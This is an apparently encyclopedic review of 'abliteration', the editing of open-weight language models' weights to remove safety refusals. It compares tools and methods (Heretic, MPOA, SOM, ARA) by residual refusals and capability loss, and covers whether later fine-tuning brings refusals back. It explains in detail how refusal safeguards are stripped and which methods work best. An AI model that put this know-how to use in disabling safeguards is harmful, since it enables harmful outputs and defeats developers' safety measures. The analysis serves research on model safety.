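Heretic, which searches automatically for an edit with low KL divergence, reduced GSM8K accuracy the most on average, while the two tools that don't search barely reduced it. Most of Heretic's average loss comes from Yi, whose accuracy fell from 70.89 to 52.08 percent. Without Yi, the mean loss would be 2.31 points. Each GSM8K score has a margin of error of about ±2.5 points, so the loss on Yi is far too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. The loss on DeepSeek is less certain, and the remaining differences, including the gain of 1.51 points, are too small to mean much.

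Yi's scores fell much less on the other two tests, by 1.56 points on MMLU (academic knowledge) and 1.54 on HellaSwag (common sense). The study suggests that the parts of a model involved in maths may overlap with those involved in refusal. If so, other edits that remove refusals from Yi should also hurt its maths, but DECCP's edit didn't. The overlap could still exist if DECCP removed less of the refusal signal.

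The comparison's main weakness is that the study didn't adjust the tools to remove equal amounts of refusal, and its main results list remaining refusals only for Heretic. A tool that barely changed a model would do very well on the benchmarks. The finding that single-pass tools preserve ability better is therefore not enough to choose a tool without knowing how many refusals each one left. The study recommends that future comparisons match the tools on refusals or on computing time. DECCP took about two minutes per model and Heretic about 45.

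Other differences between the tools could also have affected the scores. Each ran with its recommended settings, and DECCP worked with a compressed version of the model. The results come from only one run of each tool on each model. They show that a search can end with an edit that badly damages a model's arithmetic, but not that searching caused the damage. In Young's later study of ten models, edits tuned by Heretic mostly caused little loss on capability tests.

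### Why a low KL divergence can hide broken arithmetic

DeepSeek had the lowest KL divergence of the three models but lost 4.47 points in maths, while Mistral had the highest and lost almost nothing. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but there are good reasons to expect only a weak connection between KL divergence and the loss in maths.

The KL divergence score covers only the first token of a response. An answer to a maths problem may begin with "To" or "First", with the calculation coming later, so an edit can leave the opening unchanged and still disturb the tokens that carry the numbers. The harmless requests used in the search are also general instructions rather than a maths test.

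Another reason is that small errors accumulate. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, the original model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and any mistake ruins the answer. It will solve 0.99²⁰ of such problems, or about 82 percent. If the edit lowers the reliability of each step to 98 percent, the model will solve only 67 percent. At each step, the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities is

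0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.98) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.02) ≈ 0.003

This is less than a tenth of the lowest value in the December study. So a search that measured divergence in the middle of the calculation, but used only the average over single tokens, could still accept an edit that lowers accuracy by 15 points.

A high score can be equally misleading. If the original model begins its answers with "The" 90 percent of the time and with "Sure" 10 percent of the time, and the edit reverses these figures, the KL divergence is about 1.76. That is higher than for any of the eight models, although the rest of each answer might be just as good as before. Removing refusals could plausibly cause such a change, because it may make a model more likely to begin with a word of agreement.

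Young's later study provides much better evidence than three models can, because it covers 56 edited models. Across these models, first-token KL divergence did not correlate with the change in average capability (rank correlation −0.03). The two worst capability losses came from applying the corrected version of MPOA to Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-2-32B, and both edits satisfied the limit on KL divergence.

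A limit on KL divergence may still be useful for excluding wrecked models, even though the score can't rank the models that pass. Heretic had selected all 56 models under the same strict limit, so the correlation only covers edits with a low KL divergence. Differences within that narrow range didn't predict lost ability in Young's data, but an edit with a divergence of 5 could still be much worse than one with 0.05.

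Teacher-forced divergence, which covers the whole answer, tracked capability loss better. It measures how much less probable, on average, the edited model finds each token in the original model's complete answers to harmless requests. Its rank correlation with the change in capability was −0.48, so models with higher divergence tended to have lost more capability. The correlation is moderate, and many edits don't fit it. The measure still averages over tokens, so it can miss small disturbances that matter, as in the example of the 20 steps. Young proposes choosing among the candidates again with a limit on divergence over the whole answer, but hasn't yet tested whether this would have avoided the worst losses.

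### Overfitting to the search prompts

A search that tries many edits and keeps the one with the fewest refusals will partly select for luck. Suppose 40 different edits would each leave a model refusing 20 percent of harmful requests. On a sample of 100 requests, some edits will leave more than 20 refusals and others fewer. If the counts are independent, the lowest of the 40 will typically be around 11. The search would choose the edit with that count, but the model would still refuse 20 percent of new requests.

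Statisticians call this overfitting, and it can happen even when the program has no faults. Besides luck, it can happen because the search prompts are mostly about a few topics, so that an edit may suppress refusals on those topics better than on others. An edit may also remove the phrases that the program counts as refusals without making the model more willing to help. Conversely, a model may answer a request in full but add a disclaimer that the program mistakes for a refusal. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* reports a check of 900 responses in which phrase matching counted 72.2 percent as answers and a trained classifier counted 95.7 percent. The difference was mainly due to such disclaimers.

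The remedy is to test the chosen model on prompts that had no part in the search. Young did this with 972 harmful prompts, although 44 of them matched prompts in the collection the search had drawn on. Leaving out these 44 changed the results little, and only two differences between older and newer models lost statistical significance.

Refusals on the search prompts predicted refusals on the new ones fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across 42 edited models, but they were a poor basis for choosing between methods. Young compared four or five methods on each model, and repeated the comparison for the two smallest models, for twelve comparisons in all. The method with the fewest refusals on the search prompts was also the best on the new prompts in only seven of the twelve, though random guessing would have been right in about three.

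People who publish edited models often report only the refusals counted during the search. One model page from the Heretic project reported no refusals on 100 search prompts after an edit of Qwen3.8-27B. Young edited the same model twice with the same default settings, and 59 and 63 refusals remained. Overfitting can't explain this gap, because all three counts used the search's own prompts. Ordinary variation between runs also seems unlikely to explain it, because Young's two results were so close. A difference in hardware or software might be responsible, but Young hasn't yet run the project's exact edit to check.

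### How much depends on chance

Heretic first tries random versions of the edit, then uses the results to choose later versions. A starting value called a seed determines the random numbers, so two searches that differ only in their seeds can try different edits and produce different models.

The ten searches that Young repeated on the two smallest models used a second seed. In all ten, residual refusal changed by more than the choice of test prompts could explain, with a median change of 9.4 points. If d is the change in refusal between the first and second run of a search, and n is the number of searches, the typical random variation of one run is

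σ = √(Σd² / 2n)

This came to 9.2 points. The difference between two separate runs varies √2 times as much as either run, or about 13 points. Doubling that gives Young's threshold of about 26 points.

The estimate is uncertain. Three of the repeated searches differed in a technical detail as well as the seed, and without them σ falls to 7.2 points, which would lower the threshold to about 20. Young measured σ only on models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and it may differ for larger models. The variation may also be smaller when a model refuses almost nothing or almost everything, because the rate is then close to 0% or 100%, but ten pairs of runs were too few to tell.

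A single run can be misleading. After an edit with Heretic's newest method, the newer of the two small models refused 14.2 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the older one. This difference would be clearly significant in an ordinary test, because there were many prompts and both models answered the same ones. When Young repeated both searches with the second seed, the difference was 0.0 points.

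The choice of method accounted for 94 percent of the variation in refusal rates on one of the small models and 88 percent on the other, so the methods differed in ways that persisted across seeds. But a single search isn't enough to establish small differences between methods or to compare individual models.

The same problem affects Yi's loss of 18.81 points in maths. The margin of error on GSM8K accounts for the limited number of questions, but not for variation between searches. Since the search doesn't measure arithmetic, two edits with nearly identical scores could differ greatly in how much they damage it. Nobody has reported a second search on Yi, so it is unclear whether the model is easily damaged or the search happened to find a damaging edit.

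### Whether the search finds the best edits

At best, a search finds the best edit among those that it can try and that the limit allows. Young compared the selected models with eight abliterated models published by others for some of the same originals. Four of the eight refused less than the best model from the searches. With the best edit from the search, Qwen3.8-27B refused 14.0 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 1.4 percent for the published version. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the figures were 10.8 and 0.7 percent.

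These four published models had moved further from the originals, with teacher-forced divergence of 0.085 to 0.151, compared with 0.042 to 0.060 for the best searched edits. Their average capability still stayed within one point of the original's. At least on these models, the limit on KL divergence seems to have ruled out edits that would have removed more refusals with little loss of capability on the tests. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the searches, because people may publish only their best results.

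The limit was therefore too loose to exclude the edit that made Gemma-4-31B lose 21.4 points, and apparently too strict to allow some edits that did little harm. Changing the limit wouldn't solve this, because raising it admits more damaging edits and lowering it excludes more good ones, but a better score might. Short tests of arithmetic or programming on the most promising candidates would measure some of the abilities at risk directly, although the search could then overfit to them too.

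### The tool's reach

Automation has clearly let more people abliterate models, but it is less clear that it has improved the results. Noam Schwartz of the security company Alice told WXXI News that the work used to require a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. Such a laptop is surely too small for the largest models. But Financial Times journalists, who lacked a laboratory's expertise, used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to their report, reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The edited model answered questions that the original had refused. The report doesn't mention any tests of the model's other abilities, so it is evidence that removal is easy,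 but not that the model kept those abilities.

Weidmann told the newspaper in May 2026 that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He later gave a figure of more than 100 million downloads from Hugging Face alone, according to HeadTopics' *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot*, which summarises a report by the German technology publisher heise. The summary also calls Heretic the most widely used tool for abliteration. Nobody seems to have checked either count independently. Downloads are also a poor measure of the number of users, because one person may download many models or the same one several times.

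Google told the Financial Times that abliteration is a known challenge for all open models and that it tests its own models rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment. GitHub, which hosts Heretic's code, said it prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that someone could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and benefits security researchers.

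Weidmann released version 2.0 in early November 2026. Its default method, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, no longer relies on a refusal direction. The new version can also reduce repetitive or flattering answers, a use unrelated to safety. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ araçlarındaki sansürü kaldıran Heretic'in geliştiricisi evinde ölü bulundu* reports that by then the project had more than 43,000 stars (roughly equivalent to bookmarks) on GitHub.

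On 28 November 2026 Weidmann announced in a farewell message that he was ending development, and he archived the project. He named no successor and suggested that users decide among themselves how to continue. According to The Free Press Journal's *German AI Researcher Found Dead In Locked Room At Bhopal Home*, police found him dead at his home in Bhopal, India, the next day and opened an investigation.

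Archiving a GitHub project stops further changes to it but leaves the code available. Heretic's open-source licence lets anyone copy the program and develop it further. Young had already done this to add methods for the comparison.

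## Do methods that go beyond one refusal direction cost less capability?

Projection, norm preservation and automatic search all refine an edit that removes one refusal direction. Other methods remove several directions, choose the direction to limit damage to other abilities, or use no direction at all. Several of these can remove more refusals than the plain one-direction edit. Whether they preserve more capability is much less certain, because studies of several directions have mostly measured refusals, and the main independent comparison bases most of its results on a single run.

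### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the view that a single direction controls refusal. They found directions by gradient descent, the gradual adjustment also used to train a model's weights, instead of by subtracting averages. They then looked for regions in which every direction controls refusal, and found some with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Each region is a cone, which contains every combination of a few basic directions in which no direction has a negative weight. If the basic directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8, 0) but not (0.6, −0.8, 0). But the directions within a cone weren't equally effective, and as the cones gained dimensions, more of those directions had little effect on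 refusal.

Refusal directions at right angles to each other can still be part of the same mechanism, because later layers can mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased one refusal direction, another at right angles to it also became weaker in later layers. They therefore trained further directions under the stricter condition that erasing one must not change how strongly the activations express the others. They still found several, though the later ones tended to remove fewer refusals. On Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of these independent directions together removed more refusals, but it took four to remove more than the ordinary difference-in-means direction did.

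*SOM Directions are Better than One* (Piras, Mura et al., 2025) uses several directions that point in similar ways. The method fits a small grid of points, called a self-organising map (SOM), to the model's activations for harmful requests, so that each point represents a cluster of similar requests. Subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from each point gives one candidate direction per cluster. A map with a single point would give roughly the difference in means. The researchers then searched for the combination of two to seven directions that made the model comply most often.

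On 159 harmful test requests, this raised Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful answers from 15 percent with one direction to 88 percent. Gemma 2 9B's rate rose from 39 to 96 percent, while Qwen2.5-3B's rose only from 88 to 94 percent.

A weak single-direction edit may explain much of the two large gains. Wollschläger and colleagues erased one difference-in-means direction from the same two models and reported about 80 percent success on each. They used different test requests and a different judge model, but these differences probably can't explain the whole gap between 15 and 80 percent. Piras and colleagues also searched many combinations of directions but did no comparable search for the single direction. On Llama 2 7B, their single-direction edit produced no harmful answers, and they note that they could not reproduce the 22.6 percent that Arditi and colleagues reported.

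In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested edits using one to five directions on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They counted an edit as successful only if the model stopped refusing and its answer was coherent. One direction was enough to suppress ordinary safety refusals of harmful requests, and extra directions added little. But when the models were instructed to refuse everything, even five directions failed to control refusal reliably. The study covers only two small models, with 50 test requests in each setting, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from extra directions.

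Other work lies between these positions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found distinct directions with much the same effect. But refusal directions aren't always interchangeable. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding a direction for refusals due to missing knowledge led a model to cite its lack of knowledge when refusing, while adding a safety direction led to more explanations about safety. Young cites a study of Llama 3 8B in which one dominant direction governed refusal and smaller ones, such as one for role-play, modified it.

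These findings can be reconciled because, as Young points out, evidence that refusal has several dimensions doesn't establish that an edit must remove several. Wang and colleagues themselves found that different ways of computing the direction gave different directions that worked about equally well. How much the extra directions help probably depends on the model and on how good the first direction is.

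### What extra directions may take with them

For k directions at right angles to one another, the edit becomes

W' = W − (r₁r₁ᵀ + r₂r₂ᵀ + … + rₖrₖᵀ) W

This removes the component along each direction from the layer's output. If some requests trigger refusal mainly through r₂, removing only r₁ will leave those refusals in place, but the longer formula may remove them.

But useful information can also lie along r₂. Suppose r₁ = (1, 0, 0), r₂ = (0, 1, 0), and a harmless request produces the output (0, 3, 4). Removing r₁ alone leaves this output unchanged, but removing both directions changes it to (0, 0, 4). This reduces its length from 5 to 4 and loses whatever information the 3 represented.

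The damage depends mostly on what the removed directions represent, not on how many there are. In a residual stream with 4,000 dimensions, removing seven directions takes away on average less than 0.2 percent of the squared length of a random vector. A difference in means averages over many harmful topics, but a direction computed from one cluster of requests may partly represent the subject of that cluster, such as chemistry or computer security. The model needs the same information to answer harmless questions about that subject.

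Measurements by Piras and colleagues fit this concern. In Llama 2 7B, removing seven directions cut the typical distance between a harmful request's activation and the average for all harmful requests from 5.85 to 1.25, so the edited model represented quite different harmful requests much more alike. In Llama 3 8B, removing five directions reduced this spread by about half for harmful requests and about a fifth for harmless ones. The researchers take the smaller reduction for harmless requests as a sign that the edit mainly affects harmful content, but losing a fifth of the variation among harmless requests could still affect the answers.

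Piras and colleagues chose directions only by how well they removed refusals, and their main comparisons don't include tests of knowledge or reasoning. Their results therefore don't show whether the loss of variation harmed the model's abilities.

Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence of damage. When they removed three or five directions from one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, its answers began to become incoherent, which lowered the success score. Their judge model marked an answer as incoherent only for serious failures, such as endless repetition or unreadable text, and accepted answers that were merely wrong. An edit that broke arithmetic but left the prose fluent would have passed, so the test can't show that a coherent edited model kept its abilities.

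### Protecting other abilities by design

Wollschläger and colleagues' clearest evidence of a smaller loss of capability comes from choosing a single direction more carefully. They trained the direction to remove refusals of harmful requests and to cause refusals of harmless ones when added. They also penalised it if erasing it changed the model's answers to harmless requests, measuring the change by KL divergence over about 30 tokens of each answer rather than only the first.

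Across seven models, the trained direction and the difference in means both produced harmful answers at an average rate of about 72 percent, so comparing their side effects is reasonably fair. The difference in means lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, by an average of 5.6 points, while the trained direction lowered it by 3.1. On three other tests, covering academic knowledge, science questions and maths, scores rarely changed by more than two points with either direction.

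These are the researchers' own results, and they concern directions erased while the model runs. Still, they suggest that some of the usual damage comes from a poor estimate of the direction and could be avoided. On Qwen2.5-3B, a stronger penalty for changing harmless answers at first reduced the side effects with little loss of effectiveness, but beyond a certain point the direction no longer removed refusals well.

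Cristofano (2026) proposed removing unwanted components from an existing refusal direction instead of training a new one. According to Young's summary, the method estimates separate directions for capabilities and style, then makes the refusal direction perpendicular to them. Projected ablation uses the same algebra, but with the harmless average in place of these directions.

Cleaning protects only the abilities on the list. If refusal overlaps heavily with those abilities, cleaning may leave too little of the refusal direction for the method to work. Young calls the evidence for such refinements thin and notes that the preprints cover models of at most 14 billion parameters.

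A stricter method forbids any change on a chosen set of harmless prompts. Suppose the columns of a matrix K are the inputs that a layer receives on those prompts, and ΔW is the change to the layer's weights. The method requires

ΔW K = 0

so the edited layer gives exactly the same outputs as before on every protected input. Researchers borrowed this constraint from a technique for correcting individual facts in a model without disturbing others.

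Harmful requests share much of their content with harmless ones, so protecting the harmless ones limits what the edit can remove. If the protected input is (1, 0) and a harmful request gives (1, 1), the edit can change only what the layer does with the second number, and any refusal signal that depends on the first remains. Protecting more varied prompts restricts the edit further, and if their inputs cover every dimension, no edit is permitted. Young also warns that the constraint may block the removal of refusals, and did not test the method.

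Nanfack and colleagues (2026) match the whole distribution of activations. The affine method described earlier sets the component along one direction to the harmless average, but harmful and harmless activations can also differ in how widely they vary. Optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that the method uses, looks for the least costly way to turn one distribution into another. For a single component that follows a bell curve in both groups, the solution is

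T(x) = m₀ + (s₀ / s₁)(x − m₁)

where m₁ and s₁ are the average and spread for harmful requests, and m₀ and s₀ are those for harmless ones. If the harmful values average 6 with a spread of 2, and the harmless ones average 1 with a spread of 1, a harmful value of 8 becomes 2. It was one spread above the harmful average and ends up one spread above the harmless average.

This should keep activations closer to their normal range than setting them to zero. But the formula is designed for harmful requests. Applied to a harmless value of 1, it would give −1.5, well outside the usual harmless range. Any loss of ordinary abilities would therefore depend on how the method treats harmless text. Young found no public code for the method and left it out of the comparison.

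### A baseline on the same topics

Another way to clean the refusal direction is to change the harmless prompts used to compute it. Researchers usually compare harmful requests with harmless ones on general topics such as cooking and travel, so the difference between the average activations reflects topic as well as refusal. Comparing requests about attacking computers with harmless requests about computer security should cancel the difference in topic.

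Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, tested topic-matched baselines on Qwen 3.5 2B and found that they removed almost no refusals. Petrov sorted 481 harmful prompts into nine categories and wrote matching harmless prompts for each. The original model refused all ten test requests, and it still refused at least nine after edits with the topic-matched directions. With an ordinary, unmatched baseline, the same procedure removed all ten refusals when it edited any one of six layers.

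Petrov argues that subtracting two groups with the same topic leaves too small a difference. It was about a tenth as long as the unmatched one, and the paper claims that an edit based on it has less effect than the normal variation in the model's activations. But the usual abliteration formula scales the direction to length 1, so the length of the difference doesn't matter. A short difference could still give a bad direction, since random variation between prompts would make up more of it. By the paper's own measure, however, a set of topic-matched directions captured 60 percent of the refusal signal, compared with 69 percent for the unmatched ones, and that modest gap doesn't easily explain a complete failure. The result may partly reflect how the program scaled its edits, and Petrov didn't test the proposed cause separately.

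The experiment shows that a direction that looks cleaner in theory may not work, but one small model and ten test requests can't show that topic matching always fails. It also offers some evidence that the topic content in the ordinary direction does little harm, because editing any of the three best layers removed all the refusals with a KL divergence of at most 0.005 over 50 tokens of harmless answers. Petrov concludes that the topic content is inert, but this still needs testing on subjects close to the harmful ones, such as legitimate security work, where losing topic information would matter most.

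### Arbitrary-Rank Ablation

Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), the default method in Heretic 2.0, edits weight matrices without estimating a refusal direction. For each matrix, an optimisation algorithm looks for a change that moves the outputs for harmful prompts towards those for harmless prompts, while keeping the outputs for harmless prompts the same. The rank of a change is the number of independent directions it involves. The plain edit has a rank of one, while ARA's edits can have a rank in the dozens.

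This freedom could help if refusal is spread over many directions, because the method can act on any refusal signal that appears in those outputs. It could also let the algorithm fit quirks of the particular prompts used. For example, general harmless prompts may hardly use the model's programming ability, so a change that damages that ability could leave all their outputs nearly the same. Young also warns that ARA may overfit its prompts.

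ARA's developer reported that ARA did better than directional edits on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and that its advantage was greatest on recent models. The developer made these claims in a code submission to the Heretic project, without a published evaluation. To Young's knowledge, nobody had tested them independently before the November 2026 study.

### The independent comparison

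Young tested ARA and a four-direction version of SOM on the same ten models as the plain edit and MPOA, which combines projection and norm preservation. Heretic tuned all four methods under the same limit on first-token KL divergence. The table shows the share of 972 harmful prompts that each edited model still refused.

| Model | MPOA | SOM, four directions | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.9% | 42.7% | 6.1% |
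| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.0% | 38.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 45.2% | 65.2% | 26.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 40.4% | 67.8% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 3.6% | 27.3% | 13.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 65.0% | 41.7% | 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 6.9% | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 4.0% | 7.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 12.2% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 18.0% | 21.9% | 18.9% |
| Mean | 21.5% | 32.8% | 13.1% |

The SOM method left fewer refusals than the plain edit on all ten models. Its mean refusal rate was 32.8 percent, compared with 52.4 percent for the plain edit. Four of the differences exceed Young's threshold of about 26 points for ruling out chance. This supports the claim by Piras and colleagues that their method beats a plain edit, although most of the gains were smaller than the largest they reported. The extra directions may not account for all of the improvement, because Young's version of the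 method also restores row lengths and the plain edit doesn't.

MPOA removes only one direction, but it left fewer refusals than SOM on seven of the ten models. Only the differences on Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-4-31B are large enough to rule out chance, and MPOA did better on both. At least under this limit on KL divergence, refining a single direction seems to have worked better than adding three more. SOM might do better with a different number of directions or a looser limit, since the original method chose its directions without limiting KL divergence.

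ARA had the lowest mean, but it beat MPOA on five models and lost to it on five. Its lead comes from Gemma-4-31B and Olmo-3.1-32B. On the other eight models, the mean was 14.9 percent for ARA and 13.7 percent for MPOA. ARA's success on Gemma and Olmo does not prove that these two models spread refusal over many directions, because both models normalise each layer's output in a way that weakens direction-based edits, and ARA also differs from MPOA in its objective and in the edits it can try.

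These are again single runs, except on the two smallest models. Someone else's published ARA edit of Qwen3.8-27B, made with the same default settings, refused 26.4 percent of the prompts, while Young's refused 40.4 percent. The ARA edit of Gemma-4-31B slightly exceeded the limit on KL divergence when Young measured the finished model again. The limit also affected ARA more than the other methods. On all eight of the larger models, the search rejected ARA edits with fewer refusals than the one it chose because they exceeded the limit. This happened in 15 of the 24 searches with the other methods. A different limit could therefore change the ranking.

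The average losses of at most 4.2 points described earlier include the SOM and ARA edits. Averages can hide damage to one ability, but only two of the 42 main edits lost more than 8 points on any single test. OLMo-2-32B lost 13.2 points on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, after the ARA edit, and Gemma-4-31B lost 8.4 points on the same test after the SOM edit. The standard error of a single score was between 0.7 and 3.9 points, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain ARA's loss. MPOA also left fewer refusals than ARA in OLMo-2-32B and fewer than SOM in Gemma-4-31B.

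On Gemma-4-31B, though, ARA gave by far the best result. The corrected version of MPOA did far more damage than ARA, and the model still refused about 20 percent of the prompts afterward.

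## Can further training or merging restore an edited model?

The methods described so far try to limit the damage during the edit, but people have also tried to repair models afterwards. Healing means training the edited model further to try to recover lost quality. Merging means combining its weights with those of another model, often the unedited original. Few researchers have studied either as a remedy for abliteration, and Young's review of ways to limit the damage mentions no such study.

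### Labonne's experiment

The best-known attempt to restore an edited model is in Labonne's June 2024 article. He abliterated Daredevil-8B, a merged model that clearly outperformed Llama 3 8B Instruct. The edited version scored lower than the original on every benchmark in the two collections he used.

Labonne trained an edited model further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same request and trains the model to favour the better one. He chose DPO over supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, because he expected supervised fine-tuning to harm a model of this type. The model recovered most of what it had lost, but its score on the maths test GSM8K didn't improve. Labonne suggested that the preference data may have contained too little maths.

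Arithmetic is also especially sensitive to the edit itself, but results from one model aren't enough to tell whether arithmetic ability is hard to restore in general or whether this particular training didn't cover it.

Labonne called the further-trained model "fully uncensored", but he did not report how many requests it refused. He had checked the edit on four harmful requests before the further training.

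### The control that healing studies need

Labonne's edited model scored better after further training. This does not show that the training repaired the damage from editing, because the same training might have improved the original model just as much.

A fair test gives the original the same training and compares four scores. If O and E are the scores of the original and the edited model, and O′ and E′ are their scores after training, then

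repair = (O − E) − (O′ − E′)

Further training can raise an edited model's score without repairing the damage from the edit. Suppose the original model scores 70, the edit lowers this to 64, and training raises the edited model to 69. If the same training leaves the original at 70, the gap has shrunk from six points to one. If it raises the original to 75, the gap is still six points.

Even a smaller gap between the edited model and the original doesn't prove that the edited model has recovered its old ability. The original may already have been able to do most of what the training teaches, which would leave the edited model more room to improve. Whether the ability was recovered or newly learned may not matter to someone who only wants a better model, but it matters for claims about how much capability abliteration removes, because new learning can hide a loss that would be obvious in a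 comparison with an original given the same training.

Labonne didn't train the original model this way. His GSM8K result fits new learning slightly better than repair, since a model that learns from preference data should improve mainly at what the data cover. The training may instead have repaired only some kinds of damage. No published study seems to have applied this control to the capabilities of an abliterated model.

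Some models lose little capability when edited, so further training or merging has little to restore. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) applied the plain edit to six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on seven benchmarks, where they lost an average of 2.2 percent of their original scores. The three instruction-tuned models lost at most 0.6 percent, while two of the three reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, lost about 5.5 percent. One of these two, a version of Qwen3-4B, fell from 78.8 to 69.9 percent on a set of easy science questions, though its refusal rate on harmful requests fell only from 81.2 to 70.6 percent.

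To make the edited models safer, Halloran then trained them on about 243,000 ordinary instructions with answers. Halloran claims only that this training caused no large drop in general ability. When Halloran removed the same models' refusals by fine-tuning instead of editing, their scores fell by an average of 13.4 percent. That fine-tuning included harmful examples and used more aggressive settings, so it doesn't test whether training can restore an edited model, but it supports Labonne's caution about further training.

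### Whether refusals return

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, abliterated five models and then gave them ordinary supervised fine-tuning on about 260,000 examples. They also gave the unedited originals the same training, a control missing from Labonne's experiment. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each version refused.

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then trained | Original, same training |
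|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 79 |
| Mean | 90 | 6 | 61 | 94 |

Refusals came back in all five models, but to very different degrees. The training hardly changed how often four of the originals refused, so it doesn't simply make every model more cautious. The exception was SOLAR, whose original refused more often after training. The edited SOLAR then refused at least as often as the released original, but still 17 points less often than the original given the same training. On average, the edit lowered the refusal rate by 84 points, and a gap of 33 points remained after both versions received the same training.

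Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 percent of the training examples, or about 260, were refusals. These examples probably helped to bring refusals back. The researchers didn't vary the number, so it is unclear how far refusals would have returned with fewer examples or none.

In a second experiment, Glass and colleagues trained the edited models by reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores answers that the model being trained writes itself. Refusals hardly changed, averaging 7 percent afterwards. The reward model gave harmful answers low scores, so this training also favoured refusing. But an edited model that almost never refuses has few refusals to be rewarded for, whereas supervised fine-tuning gives it refusals to copy. The two experiments also used different data and settings, and the researchers warn against attributing the difference to the training method. Labonne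 used a third method, DPO, so neither result predicts whether his healed model began to refuse again.

The changes in the table are too large to be due to chance. Glass and colleagues repeated one condition five times, and the refusal rate varied only between 13 and 16 percent. But that condition used reinforcement learning and barely changed refusals, so it is weak evidence of how much the results of supervised fine-tuning vary.

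Halloran's results suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Halloran measured how often an edited model, acting as an attacker, could get another model to produce harmful content. Further training lowered this rate by an average of 37.5 percent. Some of the drop may have occurred because the edited models began refusing again, but the training could also have made them worse at writing attacks.

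Glass and colleagues didn't test knowledge or reasoning, so their study can't show whether further training restored any capability lost in the edit. It does show that a benchmark score isn't enough to judge the retrained model, because the training may improve the model's answers but also bring back the refusals that the edit was meant to remove.

### Refusals can return while the edit stays in place

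The obvious explanation for the return of refusals is that training reversed the edit. Glass and colleagues tested this by comparing two changes to the weights. If Δ is the change that the edit made and U is the change that training made, the fraction of the edit that training reversed is

−⟨U, Δ⟩ / ‖Δ‖²

The brackets mean the sum of the products of the two matrices' matching entries, and ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Δ. The fraction is 1 if training undoes the edit exactly (U = −Δ) and 0 if the two changes are at right angles. The highest value in any run was 0.0079, so training reversed less than one percent of the edit even where refusals returned completely.

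Training changed the weights along the refusal direction more than along random directions, but the new pattern differed from the original one. The row rᵀW determines which inputs make a layer write along the refusal direction r. For example, if this row is (1, 0) before the edit, the layer writes along r in response to the first input number. The edit changes the row to (0, 0). Training that restored the old mechanism would produce something like (0.5, 0), whereas (0, 0.5) would make the layer write along r in response to the second input number. For the models edited at full strength, Glass and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of only 0.071 between the added pattern and the original one, which is close to the second case.

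The models therefore seem to have learned another way to refuse, which the researchers didn't identify. They measured only the kinds of matrix they had edited, so the important changes may be elsewhere in the model.

Refusal may be easy to relearn because a model keeps some of the underlying distinctions after it stops refusing. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) examined the Dolphin models, whose developers had removed refusals by fine-tuning. When the models were given a standing instruction about safety, the researchers still found a safety direction in their activations. Strengthening this direction in the weights raised the share of safe responses from 50 to 86 percent in a 3-billion-parameter model, and to 100 percent in an 8-billion-parameter one. These models weren't abliterated, so the result only suggests what might survive in an abliterated model.

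### Averaging an edited model with its original

The simplest merge is a weighted average of two models' weights. If the original has a weight matrix W and the edited model has W + Δ, giving the edited model a share t and the original the rest produces

(1 − t) W + t (W + Δ) = W + tΔ

The plain edit has Δ = −λ r rᵀ W, so the merged matrix is W − tλ r rᵀ W, which is the plain edit with strength tλ instead of λ. In the first example of the edit, the average of the original output (2, 1) and the fully edited output (0.8, −0.6) is (1.4, 0.2), which is the output of the edit at half strength.

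Averaging a plain edit with the original model gives the same weights as a weaker edit, apart from rounding, so the two resulting models will behave identically. An automatic search like Heretic's already varies the strength of the edit, so it could have tried the weaker edit without a merge.

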